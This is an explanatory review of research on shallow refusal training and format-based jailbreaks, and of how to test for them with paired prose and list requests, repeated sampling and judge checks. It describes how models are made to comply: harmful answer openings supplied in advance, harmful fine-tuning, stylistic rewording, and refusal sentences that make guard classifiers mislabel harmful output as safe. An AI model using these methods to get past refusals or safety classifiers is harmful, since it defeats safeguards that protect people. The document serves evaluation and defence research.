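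A hard ban would avoid the problem. Korbak and colleagues describe a target that gives a forbidden output zero probability, however large its prior odds, and leaves the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged. Training a real model to match that target is harder. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a token-by-token model cannot always represent the target, and that making β very small then pushes the model towards repeating a handful of valid answers. For harmful requests, the model could presumably end up giving the same stock apology every time.

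### Where the formula stops applying

The formula describes the best possible result of one kind of training, and several of its assumptions fail in practice. The starting model π₀ has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so its odds include whatever refusals it learned there. The formula doesn't describe SFT itself, which has no reward and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. It would therefore explain only a small part of how the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model learned to refuse, since most of that learning happened in SFT.

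Developers also don't always rely on the penalty to keep a model near its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observed that explicit KL penalties often made little difference compared with stopping training once the model had moved a certain distance. Stopping early also limits how far the model moves, but it doesn't guarantee that the model reaches π*. Korbak and colleagues add that their account doesn't explain why, in earlier experiments, reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The worked example can therefore help readers reason about the trade-off, but its percentages aren't forecasts for any actual model.

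The most serious gap concerns requests unlike those in training. The formula gives an optimum for each request x separately, but training only averages the objective over the requests in its dataset. Suppose that dataset has harmful questions and harmless list requests, but no harmful list requests. Two models could behave identically on every training request, and so earn the same score, even though one refuses harmful list requests and the other complies. Which model a developer gets depends on how training on one kind of request changes behavior on another through the network's shared parameters, which the formula doesn't account for. A large Δ on the training requests therefore guarantees nothing about requests in a new format.

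### How far into an answer refusal training reaches

The made-up example at the start assumed that refusal training doesn't change the second factor. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurate that assumption is, using HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, with GPT-4 as the judge. The models tested, Llama-2 and Gemma, date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are out of date, but newer work discussed below supports parts of the diagnosis.

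Refusals in these models were strikingly uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's chat model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then gave such openings to the base versions. When they supplied "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama-2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma's. "I apologize" alone was weaker and left both at about 14%. A base model evidently already knows how a refusal continues, so training could produce safe behaviour just by making the first few words likely. (The base rates without an opening also work out at odds of roughly 2 to 1 and 6 to 1 in favour of a harmful answer. The 10 to 1 in the worked example is thus about the right order for plainly worded requests, while the 5,000 to 1 is only an illustration of a strong cue.)

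To see whether training had taken this shortcut, the researchers paired each instruction with a harmful answer from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They went through each answer one position at a time and computed

KL( π_aligned(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

When both were given the same partial harmful answer, the chat model's predictions for the next token diverged from the base model's far more at the first few tokens than at later ones, for both Llama and Gemma. A few words into a harmful answer, the two models give similar predictions. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. In the extreme case, training sets the probability of the first harmful token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The model would then never start the harmful answer itself, but would complete any that somebody else had started.

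Real models fall short of that extreme. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers when it chose its own opening. When the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the attack success rate rose to 42.1%, and with 10, 20 and 40 tokens it was 51.5%, 56.1% and 57.0%. Most of the increase comes from the first 5 tokens, which fits the diagnosis, but the rate levels off well short of 100%, so some resistance remains later in the answer. The supplied tokens also carry more information than a bare list number does.

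The same thing can happen without anyone supplying an opening. When the researchers tried a range of sampling settings, which makes a model choose less probable tokens more often, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 54.9% of the HEx-PHI instructions. Six update steps of further training on 100 harmful examples raised the model's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% and changed its predictions far more at the first few tokens than at later ones.

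Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to how people make training data. Someone writing an example refusal for SFT has no reason to write several sentences of harmful advice before refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, and once it reliably opens with an apology, it almost never produces a harmful beginning that the reward could penalize. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) expresses the second point as an equation. To a first approximation, a small change at one position affects the overall safety rate in proportion to the probability of reaching that position. If a model starts a harmful list 1% of the time, fixing what comes after that opening improves the measured safety rate a hundredth as much as it would if every answer began that way. The rest of the benefit appears only when a cue makes the model open with the list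 again.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason that applies even when the training data contains the full text of every refusal. In SFT, the push on a token's score is 1 minus the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98, but it falls to 0.01 for a word that has a probability of 0.99 because the refusal is well under way. Lyu and colleagues assume that a base model becomes nearly certain of each next token once an answer has taken a direction. They prove that if its certainty exceeds 1 − ε after some position, the gradient of the model's predictions from there on is below C√(2ε), where C is a constant that depends on the network.

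The researchers checked the assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both kinds of answer, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at what they estimated to be around 0.5. That is high for open-ended text but far from certain, and at 0.5 the push on later tokens is still half its maximum. The proof therefore explains why training would favour the opening, but it is too idealised to show that training leaves later tokens unaffected.

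Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a newer model, Olmo-3-7B. They compared the model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and found that the KL divergence peaked within the first two positions and stayed small after that. Training can also have a larger effect at later positions. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference tuning raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale.

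### Whether pretraining pulls a model back

A different explanation for fragile refusals is based on how much data the model was trained on for each behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to what they learned in pretraining when later training disturbs them. They treat a language model as a compression program. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so text that the model predicts well needs few bits, and training a model to predict a dataset amounts to training it to compress that dataset.

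A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it does best overall by favouring the larger dataset. Ji and colleagues consider a model trained on pretraining data, then on much smaller alignment data, and then on a still smaller dataset that someone adds later. They prove that as the last dataset grows, compression gets worse for both earlier ones, but it worsens about k times as fast for the alignment data, where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. They compare these two datasets to springs in series, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same force. Olmo 3's post-training data is less than 1% the size of its pretraining data, so its k would be over 100.

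The theorem makes some strong assumptions. One is that the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. Another is that the model learns from all three datasets combined, whereas developers train on them one after another, which normally gives the most recent data an advantage.

The first experiment tested whether undoing fine-tuning is easier than continuing it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 and Llama-3 base models on three datasets and saved three checkpoints from each run. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones (inverse). The training loss was lower in the inverse direction in all 27 comparisons. On general instructions, one pair of losses was 0.167 for inverse and 0.235 for forward. On safety data the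 differences were often tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The two directions use different target texts, so part of the difference could arise because earlier checkpoints write more predictable answers.

In the second, more direct experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety declined faster before levelling off. A parallel test with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The effect also grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

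Huang and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026 and found that a model fine-tuned to misbehave also recovers quickly when it trains on benign data. They also found that a pull towards pretraining can't be the whole explanation. Among models that had returned to the original safety score, those with more past safety training relearned safe behaviour faster, so that training still had an effect the score didn't show.

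Huang and colleagues' results on the variety of refusals are more relevant to formatting. They fine-tuned models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to a mix of styles. Among models with the same safety rate, those trained on the narrower sets lost their refusals faster during later training, even when it used ordinary harmless instructions. In a simplified version of their theory, the force that undoes an aligned model's training grows with Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of safe answers that use token i at a given position. At the first position, the sum is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token and 0.1 if ten first tokens are equally common. They didn't measure this force inside a model, and they describe their experiments as consistent with the theory.

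Ji and colleagues did not test whether elasticity applies to output format, and *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) interprets their theory as a claim about data volume that only indirectly implies that genre or style matters. The closest link between elasticity and format comes from Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two chat models on harmless instruction data, choosing samples by the size of the update each would cause. The samples with the largest updates were mostly format mismatches, where the target was a terse answer and the model would normally write a long one. Training on these left Llama-3.1-8B closer to its pretrained version (a KL divergence of 0.51) than training on samples with mid-sized updates did (0.68), and the Qwen model showed the same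 pattern. The update directions also pointed partly back towards the pretrained weights, with modest effect sizes of 0.18 to 0.41 in the final layer. The mismatched samples also differed from the others in task, and they concerned short answers, so the result is suggestive at best for lists.

The timing also differs, because elasticity describes what happens when somebody trains a model further, and a user who asks for a list doesn't change any weights. A model that answers the request therefore hasn't rebounded. The theory could help explain why the help-desk model became less safe after tuning on numbered steps. For the user's request, it can explain at most why the prior was already so strong.

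### Two accounts of why the cue works

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for failed refusals that researchers still use. The first is competing objectives. The model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can force it to choose between them. The second is mismatched generalization, in which a request falls within what the model learned in pretraining but outside what refusal training covered, so the model responds as though it had no safety training.

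The KL formula clarifies the difference between competing objectives and mismatched generalization. With competing objectives, refusal training covered the request, but the reward for refusing was too small to overcome the prior. Wei and colleagues cite the KL penalty used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, as a sign that this trade-off is built in. Mismatched generalization occurs when training never applied the reward to requests of that kind, so there is no reward to weigh against the prior.

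Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful prompts with GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both now long out of date, and labelled the answers by hand. When the request came with rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, GPT-4 complied with 25% of the prompts and Claude with 16%. When the rules were reversed to encourage an apology, both rates were 0%. The failure therefore occurred because the rules made a refusal hard to write, as competing objectives would imply, and not just because the prompt contained extra instructions.

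The effect of output format is hard to classify. Asking for the answer in JSON raised GPT-4's compliance from 3% to 34%, and Claude's from 0% to 9%. Wei and colleagues treat style constraints as an example of competing objectives, because a refusal in the usual professional prose would break the constraint, but elsewhere in the same paper they list unusual formats such as JSON under mismatched generalization. Both explanations could be true, and a compliance rate can't distinguish between them.

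A numbered list is not an unusual format, which might seem to favour competing objectives. But refusal training could still lack harmful requests for lists, even if the model has seen millions of lists elsewhere. The useful comparisons are ones where the two accounts imply different results:

| What to vary or add | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Formats with different prior odds, all equally rare in the refusal data | Compliance rises with the prior odds | Compliance is high across the formats, whatever their prior odds |
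| A format the model can follow but rarely chooses, missing from the refusal data | Mostly refusals | Often compliance |
| Harmful list requests in reinforcement learning, with the same reward gap and penalty | Compliance falls only as far as the formula allows | Compliance falls to about the rate for plain requests |

The third comparison is the most informative for someone repairing a model, because it also tests the obvious fix. But if the developer adds the new refusals during SFT instead, that changes the starting model's odds, so either account could explain an improvement.

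Existing retraining results don't settle which of two explanations is right. If the retrained Vicuna copy refused more often because the stray space had become familiar, that would support mismatched generalization. But it may have refused more often because its list habit had weakened, which would have lowered the prior odds and would fit competing objectives.

Examining a model's internal states could help show whether it failed to detect the harm in a request or detected it and answered anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish these failures, which need opposite remedies. The first calls for more or better safety data, and the second for a repair to how the model uses what it detected. The paper cites earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. It also tried to tell the two failures apart with a probe,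 a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, but the method was unreliable and the paper withdrew it.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) used probes to show that signs of harmfulness in a model's internal state became clearer the further it got into a harmful answer, provided the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and read the state there. The signal was much weaker at the last token of the answer. The models could apparently still recognise the harm while writing it, which counts against the idea that they had simply missed it. This doesn't rule out mismatched generalization, because a model might recognise harm in a new format without having learned to refuse there.

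## Testing whether refusals survive a change of format

Ordinary safety tests can miss a formatting habit that overrides refusal training, because they include each request only once, in the wording the benchmark's writers chose. To find out whether refusals survive a change of format, a tester has to make each request in two formats and compare the answers.

### Asking for the same thing twice

Each test item is a pair of requests about the same harmful subject, one for ordinary prose and one for a list. The grammar, level of detail, system prompt and chat template stay the same. A pair on a harmless subject might be "Write a paragraph about healthy snacks" and "Write a list of healthy snacks". Both are commands of similar length, so a difference between the answers probably comes from the format.

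Every request needs a fresh conversation, because earlier turns affect refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models for contentious opinions about institutions. When a model had first answered a neutral factual question on the same topic, compliance fell for all nine, by about 18 percentage points overall.

Suppose a tester runs 400 harmful pairs and gets these results:

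| | Answered as a list | Refused as a list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered as prose | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Refused as prose | 34 | 340 | 374 |
| Total | 50 | 350 | 400 |

The ASR is 50/400, or 12.5%, for lists and 26/400, or 6.5%, for prose. ASR inflation is therefore 6 percentage points. In 356 of the pairs the model did the same thing both times, and those pairs say nothing about which format is riskier. The evidence lies in the 44 pairs that disagree. If the format made no difference, they should split roughly 22 to 22, and McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even. With b pairs answered only as a list and c answered only as prose, the statistic is

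(b − c)² / (b + c) = (34 − 10)² / (34 + 10) = 576/44 ≈ 13.1

If there were no real difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of tests and reach 13.1 in about 0.03%. The 95% confidence interval for the inflation runs from 2.8 to 9.2 points, so the effect is very probably real but its size is uncertain. A tester who treated the two formats as separate samples of 400 would get a statistic of 8.4, because that calculation ignores that both samples cover the same subjects.

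The closest published match to this design varies wording and language instead of output format. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models 370 harmful requests in five versions: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They compared each new version with the original on each model, using 20 McNemar tests in total. With that many tests, at least one false positive is likely even if the changes have no effect, so they used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Six of the 20 differences remained significant, and in most of those the new wording made the model safer.

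Their typical test had only 26 disagreeing pairs, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if those pairs split about 78 to 22 or more unevenly, roughly the split in the worked example. By the usual approximation, the same chance of detecting a 60 to 40 split would take about 190 disagreeing pairs. If pairs disagree as often as they do in the example, that means more than 1,700 pairs in total. A result of "no significant difference" from a few hundred pairs is therefore weak evidence that the format makes no difference, especially for a model that seldom complies in either format.

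### Repeated samples and harmless requests

A chat model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The temperature setting controls how often it picks less probable tokens, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed label at least once among refusal, partial answer and full answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also worked out how often a smaller number of samples gives the same label as the majority of all five:

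| Temperature | One sample | Three samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

These figures flatter the small samples a little, since the samples under test also count towards the majority.

Random changes of this kind add to both groups of disagreeing pairs. They make the comparison noisier without favouring either format, as long as both formats get the same number of samples and the same scoring rule. The choice of scoring rule can greatly change the results. If a model answers a harmful request 5% of the time, a tester who takes the majority of ten samples will almost always record a refusal, while one who counts any harmful answer among the ten will record a successful attack about 40% of the time. Both rules are defensible, the second because an attacker can try repeatedly, but the tester should choose one before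 seeing the results.

Another option keeps the rates instead of reducing them to yes or no. For request i, let pᵢ be the share of samples the model answers. The average inflation over n requests is then

(1/n) Σ [pᵢ(list) − pᵢ(prose)]

Jordan uses the same kind of average, with ten samples per request, and estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing whole requests from the test set. Redrawing individual answers would make the result look too precise, since ten answers to one request are not independent. Jordan found that, for the same reason, precision depended mainly on the number of requests, so a tester with a fixed budget should usually add subjects before samples.

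Repeating the unchanged request also shows how often the label changes when the format doesn't. Zhou and colleagues did this five times at temperature 0 with two of their models. Almost all of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed in wording, yet no safety label changed for any of the 370 requests. Larsen found label changes for 5% to 12% of prompts at the same temperature, but used smaller models and three labels instead of two. The results therefore don't contradict each other, but testers can't assume that the noise level measured on another model applies to theirs.

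The harmful pairs need matching harmless pairs, in the same two formats and with similar vocabulary, to catch over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Suppose a model answers more harmful requests in the list format. If it also refuses fewer harmless ones, the format has probably made it more willing to answer anything. If it refuses as many harmless requests or more, the format has made it worse at telling the two kinds apart. Without the harmless pairs, a later fix that taught the model to refuse every list would look like a complete success.

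Zhou and colleagues reworded XSTest's harmless requests in the same ways. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of them were answered in their original form but refused in at least one new version. Among the harmful requests, 5% to 13% went from a safe response to a harmful one. The two sets cover different topics, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but rewording clearly changed refusals in both directions.

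The layout of a harmless prompt can trigger a refusal in a recent model. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the requests with forty digits written compactly. When the same digits had spaces between them, it refused 44%, and the interface labelled such refusals as cybersecurity cases. The audit's evidence suggests that the refusals depended on the prompt rather than the answer, which was the same in both conditions. Two other Claude models produced no such refusals, and none occurred in the audit's re-check runs in November.

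### ASR inflation in 36 models

In the largest test of style patterns, Xiao and colleagues started with seven public sets of harmful requests, including AdvBench, HarmBench and MedSafetyBench, a set of medical requests. They asked GPT-4o to shorten each request to a phrase stating its harmful core, using only words already in the request, and treated whatever it removed as the style pattern. A second model checked that the meaning of each phrase followed from the original request, and the researchers read 100 examples themselves. After leaving out the 4% of requests that GPT-4o hadn't changed, they had 2,134 pairs of original and shortened requests.

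They then ran both versions on 36 models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The full request had a higher ASR than the bare phrase on 32 of them, and a paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.0002. The average difference is therefore very unlikely to be zero, though the p-value doesn't measure its size. The p-value also overstates the evidence somewhat if the test counted each model as an independent case, because many of the models belong to the same families. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the scoring with two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, the pattern was much the same.

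Mistral's models had the most inflation, followed by DeepSeek, OLMo, Qwen and GPT, while Gemma and Llama had little or even negative inflation. GPT's rank means little because it rests on a single model, GPT-4o-mini. The newest of the 36 models dates from early 2025, so the rates describe older models. Within that group, neither size nor release date was significantly related to inflation, so there was no sign that the problem was fading as models improved.

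Inflation also varied by benchmark. On MedSafetyBench and SORRY-Bench, 34 of the 36 models showed it. The harmful requests in XSTest are so blunt that models answered only about 3% of them even in their full form, so a style pattern could make little difference. Longer style patterns were associated with slightly more inflation, but the correlation was only 0.129, which means that length accounts for less than 2% of the variation between requests. A model's attention to the style words predicted its inflation better than length did.

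### Is the bare phrase a fair baseline?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that benchmarks report inflated ASRs, because the published rates include the effect of the style pattern. But the rate for the bare phrase could just as well be too low. People rarely type a fragment and expect a full answer. Given only "healthy snacks", a model might define the term, ask what the user wants, or offer a few general remarks. If it treats a harmful fragment that way, the judge finds no harmful answer, even though the model has not refused.

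Most of the shortened requests printed in the paper are short verb phrases, closer to "choose healthy snacks" than to a bare noun. They read like commands, which makes them somewhat better requests. But many of the originals were questions, and the grammar study by Klerings and colleagues suggests that changing a question into a command can matter in itself.

The shortening also removes some content along with the style. One HarmBench example loses a demand for detailed instructions and a condition about the equipment available. An AdvBench request for a script becomes a phrase that no longer mentions one. In such cases, the user asks for something more specific and usable in the full version, so a higher ASR could be due to the content requested rather than the format.

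An appendix to the study has a cleaner experiment. The researchers picked 50 harmful phrases by hand and added each of six ready-made style patterns to them, leaving the harmful part unchanged. The table gives the average change in ASR over the 36 models.

| Style added | Change in ASR, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| List | +1.5 |
| Code | +3.5 |
| Legal document | +5.1 |
| Poem | +10.2 |
| News story | +13.4 |
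| Shakespearean English | +28.7 |

This control addresses the objection about lost content, because both versions keep all the harmful content. The baseline is still a fragment, though, and the experiment apparently has no plain full-sentence version to compare it with. The small rise for lists limits how much the fragment can matter. All six styles turn the phrase into a complete request, so if completeness were enough to raise the ASR substantially, the list version should have risen substantially too. Unless asking for a list also made the models more cautious, completing the sentence accounts for only a point or two, and most of the rise for poems, news stories and Shakespearean English must come from something else about those styles.

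The experiment therefore supports the general claim about style much better than any claim about lists. With 50 phrases, an average rise of 1.5 points is less than one extra harmful answer per model. An average can hide a few models with a large effect, and Xiao and colleagues found a much stronger effect in a model they had tuned on lists. But for chat models as released, this is weak evidence that a simple request for a list defeats refusal training. The Shakespearean result, an increase in 31 of the 36 models, shows only that an unusual style can defeat it.

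A test could use three versions of each request: the bare phrase, a plain full sentence, and the same sentence with a request for a list. Comparing the first two would show the effect of completing the sentence, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the list.

### Refusals that flip when the wording changes

A new wording may also change which requests the model answers without changing the overall ASR. Zhou and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 14.9% of the original requests, and none of the four rewordings had a higher rate. Yet the model gave a harmful answer to 27.8% of the requests in at least one of the five versions. For all five models, this combined rate was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points higher than the rate for the worst single version. A developer who finds the same ASR for prose and lists should therefore also check the combined rate.

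In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) studied the same instability using requests that a model had already refused, 65 for GPT-4o and 66 for GPT-4.1. The requests were for things like malicious code or the text of a ransom note. Heverin rephrased each one 25 times by giving the model a role, changing the amount of detail, adding limits, making the request hypothetical or making it more abstract, then labelled the 3,274 usable runs by hand.

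GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the rephrased requests and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But for 27.7% of the original requests, GPT-4o gave a partial or full answer to at least one of the 25 rephrasings, and GPT-4.1 did so for 31.8%. If the failures had been spread evenly across requests, the same refusal rates would have produced at least one failure for about 67% and 74% of them. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in a minority of requests, and each model refused all 25 rephrasings of most requests.

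The kind of artifact requested mattered more than the phrasing:

| Artifact requested | GPT-4o, answered in part or full | GPT-4.1, answered in part or full |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware text | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Keylogger code | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Other or mixed | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Malware code | 0% | 0% |

The type of rephrasing had a statistically significant but small effect. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was below 0.09 for both models. The table fits the idea that refusals depend on the form of the answer, since a ransom note and a working program differ in format. But they also differ in danger, and a model might reasonably refuse to write a program more readily than a threatening letter. With about 65 requests in four categories, a few fragile requests could also account for much of the gap.

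The design makes the flip rate hard to interpret. Heverin included only requests that the model had refused at the start, so results could change in just one direction, as if the worked example had kept the 34 pairs and dropped the 10. The study also doesn't describe a test that ran the unchanged request 25 times, so some of the flips may be the random variation that Larsen measured. A model with a small chance of answering will look unstable if asked often enough. The study is good evidence that one refusal doesn't guarantee the next, but weaker evidence about how much the rephrasing contributed. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from 2025, so neither set of rates describes current models.

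### When the format changes the request

Some of Heverin's rephrasings replaced the original request with one for a general, non-operational description. A model that refuses to write a program but explains in broad terms what such programs do may be following its policy correctly. Changing the output format raises the same difficulty because it can also change how much information is requested. A list of names requires less detail than a paragraph of explanation, a list of ordered steps requires more, and a poem about a dangerous process may contain nothing anybody could use.

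In one experiment, Jordan took 265 requests that models had refused, all for usable content such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models no longer refused 263 of them. Since the topic hadn't changed, the models were evidently responding to what the answer would let someone do. A researcher who ran a paired test comparing instructions in prose with an explanation in bullet points would find a very large effect and wrongly attribute it to the bullet points.

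Testers can check whether a reworded request keeps its harmful intent before they run any model. Zhou and colleagues used a judge model for this. It rated the intent as preserved in 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but in only 82% of the indirect questions. The indirect questions had lowered DeepSeek-V3's rate of harmful answers from 18.9% to 6.8%, and part of that apparent safety gain probably came from softer requests. Leaving out the rewordings that had lost their intent hardly changed the combined rate across versions, which fell from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

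These ratings are uncertain. Jordan used pairs of models to judge, from the request alone, whether a full answer would be usable or merely explanatory. Two OpenAI models agreed on 92% of 2,490 requests, but a pair from two different developers agreed on only 76% of a smaller set of borderline requests. For a format test, it may be safest to keep only the request pairs where every rater agrees that a complete answer would provide the same thing in either format, even if that makes the test set smaller.

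### How judges mislead

A judge that makes the same mistakes in both formats makes the comparison less clear, but one that makes more mistakes on lists can show ASR inflation where there is none. Suppose the model in the worked example really answered 6.5% of requests in each format, and the judge mistook 6.4% of its list-format refusals for harmful answers while reading every prose response correctly. The measured rates would still be 12.5% for lists and 6.5% for prose.

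Keyword matching is especially prone to this error because models often decline without using a stock refusal phrase. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classified refusals from 16 models, found that 22% to 34% of non-compliant responses from Qwen models were implicit, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed an alternative task in 67% of its refusals. If a user asks for a dangerous list and the model gives a list of safe alternatives without apologizing, a keyword judge would record a successful attack.

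A lower refusal rate doesn't always mean more harmful answers. When Zhou and colleagues translated the requests into Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 58.6%, but its rate of harmful answers also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. They cut answers off at 256 tokens, so they may have missed some harm that came later. Keyword rules can also underestimate harm. The one they tried labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe, while their judge model found between 4% and 20%, depending on the model and the wording.

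Even with a good judge, the ASR depends on how partial answers are counted. In Larsen's test of Llama 3.1 8B, the judge labelled 5.9% of responses as full answers and 10.9% as partial ones, which hedged or gave limited information. The ASR is 5.9% if partial answers count as refusals and 16.8% if they count as successes. This choice could easily affect some formats more than others, since a model may produce the numbered items the user asked for but keep each one vague. Reporting full and partial answers separately for each format shows how much the choice matters.

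Two capable judges can also differ by more than a small format effect. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku score the same set of about 35,000 responses. They gave the same label to 89% of them, but Llama labeled 5.6% as full answers and Claude labeled 8.3%. A single judge can also give different labels to identical responses. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same response all five times at temperature 0 for each of 154 prompts, and Claude gave mixed labels to nine of those sets.

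The style of an answer can affect whether a safety classifier labels it harmful. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to restyle responses and then ran several safety classifiers on them. When harmful answers were retold as stories, the share missed rose by 12 to 24 percentage points for three of the classifiers, while human labels barely changed. Bullet points slightly improved every classifier's accuracy. A format test that relies on such a classifier may therefore understate the ASR for stories and detect slightly more of the harm in lists than in prose. Even that small difference matters when the effect under study is only a point or two.

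A more serious flaw affects guard models, classifiers trained to label requests and responses as harmful or safe. Many label a response safe if it contains a refusal phrase, even when harmful content follows. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine guards by adding each of three standard refusal sentences in turn to responses that people had labelled harmful, and changing nothing else. It counted the responses for which at least one of the sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to safe.

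WildGuard had the worst result. In one test set, adding a refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses changed its verdict on 37.7% of them, while adding an unrelated sentence there, such as a fact about geography, changed it on 0.7%. WildGuard detected only 67.4% of these responses without an added sentence, so the refusal sentences hid more than half of what it could detect. In a second test set, adding the refusal sentence to the end changed its verdict on 59.4% of harmful responses.

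Feng and colleagues attribute the flaw to training data. WildGuard's training data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". It has no responses that apologise and then comply, so the guard had no examples from which to learn that the two can occur together. Two guards trained on more varied examples of safe responses were far less affected, with rates of 5.6% and 4.9%, close to their rates for unrelated sentences. This fits the explanation, though these guards also differ in other ways. In three model families, smaller guards were generally easier to mislead than larger ones.

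Across seven guards, switching off a small set of internal components cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4% when a refusal sentence came at the start, with little change in ordinary accuracy.

This flaw matters for format tests because a model with competing habits of refusing and making lists may well do both, apologizing first and then giving the requested list. A guard with this weakness would label many of those answers safe and so understate ASR inflation. Wang and colleagues also used WildGuard as the judge in their experiments on "Okay" and refusal in Olmo 3, so their counts could miss harmful answers that contain refusal wording. The two guards that Xiao and colleagues used as extra judges are less vulnerable. In their 8-billion-parameter versions, a refusal sentence at the start changed about 6% of verdicts on the first test set.

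Researchers can address this by checking the judge's labels against human labels separately for each format. Zhou and colleagues made a similar check for each language. A person labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For harmful answers, kappa was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in the mixture. A format test needs the same figures for prose and for lists, and its sample must include enough apologetic lists and lists of safe alternatives to expose the errors described here.

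### Tests of current models

A search of 2026 papers and summaries of system cards, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and safety, found no test in which researchers asked a current leading model for the same harmful subjects in different output formats. Xiao and colleagues recommended reporting benchmark results both for the harmful core alone and for that core combined with common style patterns, but the developers' published summaries group their results in other ways.

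Anthropic's July 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic's September summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Neither summary separates the results by output format, so readers can't tell whether requests for lists, tables or code accounted for more than their share of the undesirable responses.

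OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview says the improvement extends to longer interactions. The jailbreak tests may include unusual formats, but a single overall rate can't show how much those formats affected refusals.

Outside researchers could run the paired test through the companies' public interfaces, but some refusals come from a separate filter that blocks the request rather than from the model's training. Jordan logs these blocks separately in the benchmark tests, and a format test should do the same, because a filter that reacts to layout would need a different fix from a model that does. The companies also update models without changing their names. Only one of the nine models in Jordan's study had a fixed version, so anyone who repeats the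 work on the other eight may be testing a different model.

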